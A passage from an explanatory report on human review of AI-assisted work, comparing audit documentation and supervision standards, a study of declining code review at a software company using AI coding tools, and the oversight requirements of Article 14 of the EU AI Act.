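Before audit work starts, supervisors tell team members what each procedure is for and direct them to report significant problems. They supervise more closely when the risk of a material misstatement is higher, and they consider each person's knowledge and skill. The engagement partner, who leads the audit, can ask others to help with supervision but keeps primary responsibility. She must personally review enough of the documentation to determine whether the significant judgements were appropriate and the evidence supports the opinion.

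The PCAOB's documentation standard, *AS 1215*, requires the audit file to show that the team performed the work, who did it, who reviewed it and when. An experienced auditor with no connection to the audit must be able to understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions from the file. The version that takes effect on 15 December 2026 keeps these requirements. In its explanation of the standard, the PCAOB adds that initialled steps on a checklist need supporting documents. Likewise, when an AI agent ticks off its own requirements, the ticks need supporting evidence.

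The supervision standard has stricter procedures for work by another accounting firm. The lead auditor reviews the other firm's written plan and can require changes. Afterwards, the other firm has to affirm in writing that it followed the instructions, or explain where it departed from them. The lead auditor must still review the supporting documents. A manager could treat an AI agent's closing summary in the same way, using it to decide what to check.

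Auditors also have to supervise specialists who know more than they do, such as property appraisers. They agree beforehand who will test the data, who will evaluate the assumptions and who will evaluate the methods. Afterwards, they compare the specialist's findings with other evidence and investigate any contradictions. For example, if a specialist values a building at $40 million but it sold for $25 million last month, the auditor can notice the discrepancy without redoing the valuation.

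*AS 1201* doesn't mention AI, so applying it to AI agents requires inference. It assigns responsibility to people, and the natural reading is that an auditor who has an agent match invoices to payments is as responsible for that work as if she had done it herself. An action log could be much better evidence than her initials that the matching took place. But a log of 400 actions would fail the other part of the documentation test if an outside auditor couldn't follow it.

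Under the PCAOB's *AS 1220*, an engagement quality reviewer also evaluates the team's significant judgements by reviewing documents and holding discussions with the partner and the team. These discussions are only as useful as the team's own understanding of the work. If an AI agent chose the method and nobody on the team can defend it, the reviewer has found a problem, regardless of the agent's explanation.

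The UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI in auditing in June 2025. It also reviewed the largest firms and found that they weren't formally monitoring how automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

### Code review and automated tests

A developer who has finished changing a program usually submits the change as a pull request. Automated tests run the new code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Another developer reads the changed lines, comments on them, and either approves the change or asks for corrections. Once approved, the change is merged into the shared code. If it causes trouble later, someone can submit another change that undoes it.

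Tests and code review are both forms of output review. A code reviewer sees how the program works, but she doesn't need to know how its author, human or AI, came to write it. The pull request records the changed lines, the comments, the approvals and often the test results. The company or project decides who is responsible for a defect.

The most detailed evidence on what AI does to this routine comes from He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. They studied a mid-sized software company that let its developers spend without limit on AI coding tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

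Among 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests written per month rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of the increase may have causes other than AI. The study's main estimate of the gain associated with AI is about 1.46 times, and developers chose when to start using it.

The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

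| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, but the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but it is unlikely that all of them did.

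He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though by the same figures the share of pull requests that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have become more selective, or developers may have abandoned more of their work, so it's unclear whether review got better or worse.

### What a flat revert rate can show

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company, even as people reviewed less of the code. It would be easy to conclude that the lost reviews hadn't been finding much. To see why this doesn't follow, let q be the share of proposed changes with a serious defect, d the share of those defects that review catches, and v the share of missed defects that somebody later notices and reverts. The revert rate is then roughly

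r = q × (1 − d) × v.

Three quite different situations, with invented figures, give the same rate:

| | Defective changes per 1,000 | Caught in review | Missed defects | Share later reverted | Reverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original situation | 100 | 40% | 60 | 1 in 3 | 20 |
| Weaker review, fewer defects noticed later | 100 | 20% | 80 | 1 in 4 | 20 |
| Weaker review, better code | 75 | 20% | 60 | 1 in 3 | 20 |

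In the middle row, a third more defects reach customers, but the revert rate stays the same because people notice or undo a smaller share of them. That could happen if fewer developers know the code well, or if they repair a defect with a new change instead of reverting the old one. In the bottom row, review has become half as effective, but the product is no worse because the code had fewer defects to begin with. A fourth possibility is that the company's AI reviewers caught the defects people no longer looked for, which would keep d the same.

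A flat rate also does not reflect growth in volume. If a company ships twice as many changes and the same share are defective, its customers receive twice as many defects. The researchers estimate that, at the company they studied, reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8.

After the target was announced, pull requests in the study that were labelled as AI-authored were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts. This figure measures how often AI-authored changes undo earlier work, not how often other people undo AI-authored changes.

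The researchers also checked whether bug fixes followed AI-authored changes. In the two weeks after such a change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (a project's store of code) than to open a new feature there. But the researchers couldn't tell whether a fix touched the same files as the original change, and they didn't count fixes by colleagues.

The flat revert rate is still some evidence against widespread, obvious breakage, since developers would have had to undo the faulty code and the rate would probably have risen. He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly, and they accept that reverts and quick fixes miss some defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. That reading is fair. The silent defects that reviewers are meant to catch are the least likely to show up in these figures.

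### Do reviewers treat AI's code differently?

Evidence from public code is mixed on whether people review AI-assisted work less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for most of it. Human comments per thousand lines of code also declined, which suggests reviewers are paying less attention to each line.

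*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. When people worked without AI, core members got the faster approval and lighter scrutiny. The pattern with AI is worrying because reviewers would most want to look for mistakes by the people who know a project least.

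Studies seem to conflict on how quickly AI-written code merges, but they make different comparisons. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than human ones, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments. These averages cover different people and tasks, and developers may give agents smaller jobs in public projects. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-authored changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging. That estimate compares changes by the same author in the same month and adjusts for size.

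### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies across professions, but its oversight rules cover only systems it classes as high-risk. These include certain systems used in employment, education and law enforcement. The rules would probably cover an AI agent that ranks job applicants but not one that compares steel suppliers.

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. Some are built in by the provider, and others are for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

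- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Monitoring and stopping the system are process review, while interpreting and overriding its output are output review. A separate article, Article 12, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Neither article sets a detection rate that overseers must reach.

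The requirement on automation bias is unusual in naming a psychological problem, but making people aware of the bias is a weak remedy, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions didn't prevent it. Much also depends on the deployer, because a provider can design a screen that makes the evidence easy to find but can't stop an employer from giving one person 200 applications to review in a day.

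*Article 14* has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and education, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

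The amendment also weakened a duty that already applies to all AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, organisations no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about AI. They must support staff in learning about it, but don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### Whether the rules help people find errors

The professions differ most in the records they require:

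| | What the reviewer examines | What record must exist | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Mainly output: filings and advice | No general record of how the work was done | The lawyer, and sometimes her supervisor |
| Auditing | Process and output | Procedures, evidence, conclusions, and who did and reviewed the work | Primarily the engagement partner |
| Software | Mainly output: the code and test results | Usually the change, comments and approvals | Depends on the company or project |
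| *Article 14* | Process and output, for high-risk systems | Automatic logs, under Article 12 | Provider and deployer, each for its own duties |

Direct evidence that any of these rules increases the share of errors caught is hard to find. Courts sanction only errors that somebody noticed, so sanctions can't be used to estimate how many others lawyers caught before filing or how many remain undetected. The audit standards usefully let an outsider find a mistake later, but the UK regulator's finding suggests that even large firms don't know whether their automated tools have made audits better or worse.

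Legal and audit rules both make a named person answer for accuracy, and this requirement has the best indirect support. Holding people accountable for accuracy reduced errors among Skitka's students, though not significantly among professional pilots. But the experiments used simulated flight tasks, and the results may not apply to a partner who signs an audit opinion, since her career is already at stake.

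A software company could test its own review more directly than a court or an audit regulator can. Each quarter, it could plant defects in a sample of pull requests and compare the shares caught by human and AI reviewers. It would then notice a fall in the human detection rate even if its revert rate hadn't changed.
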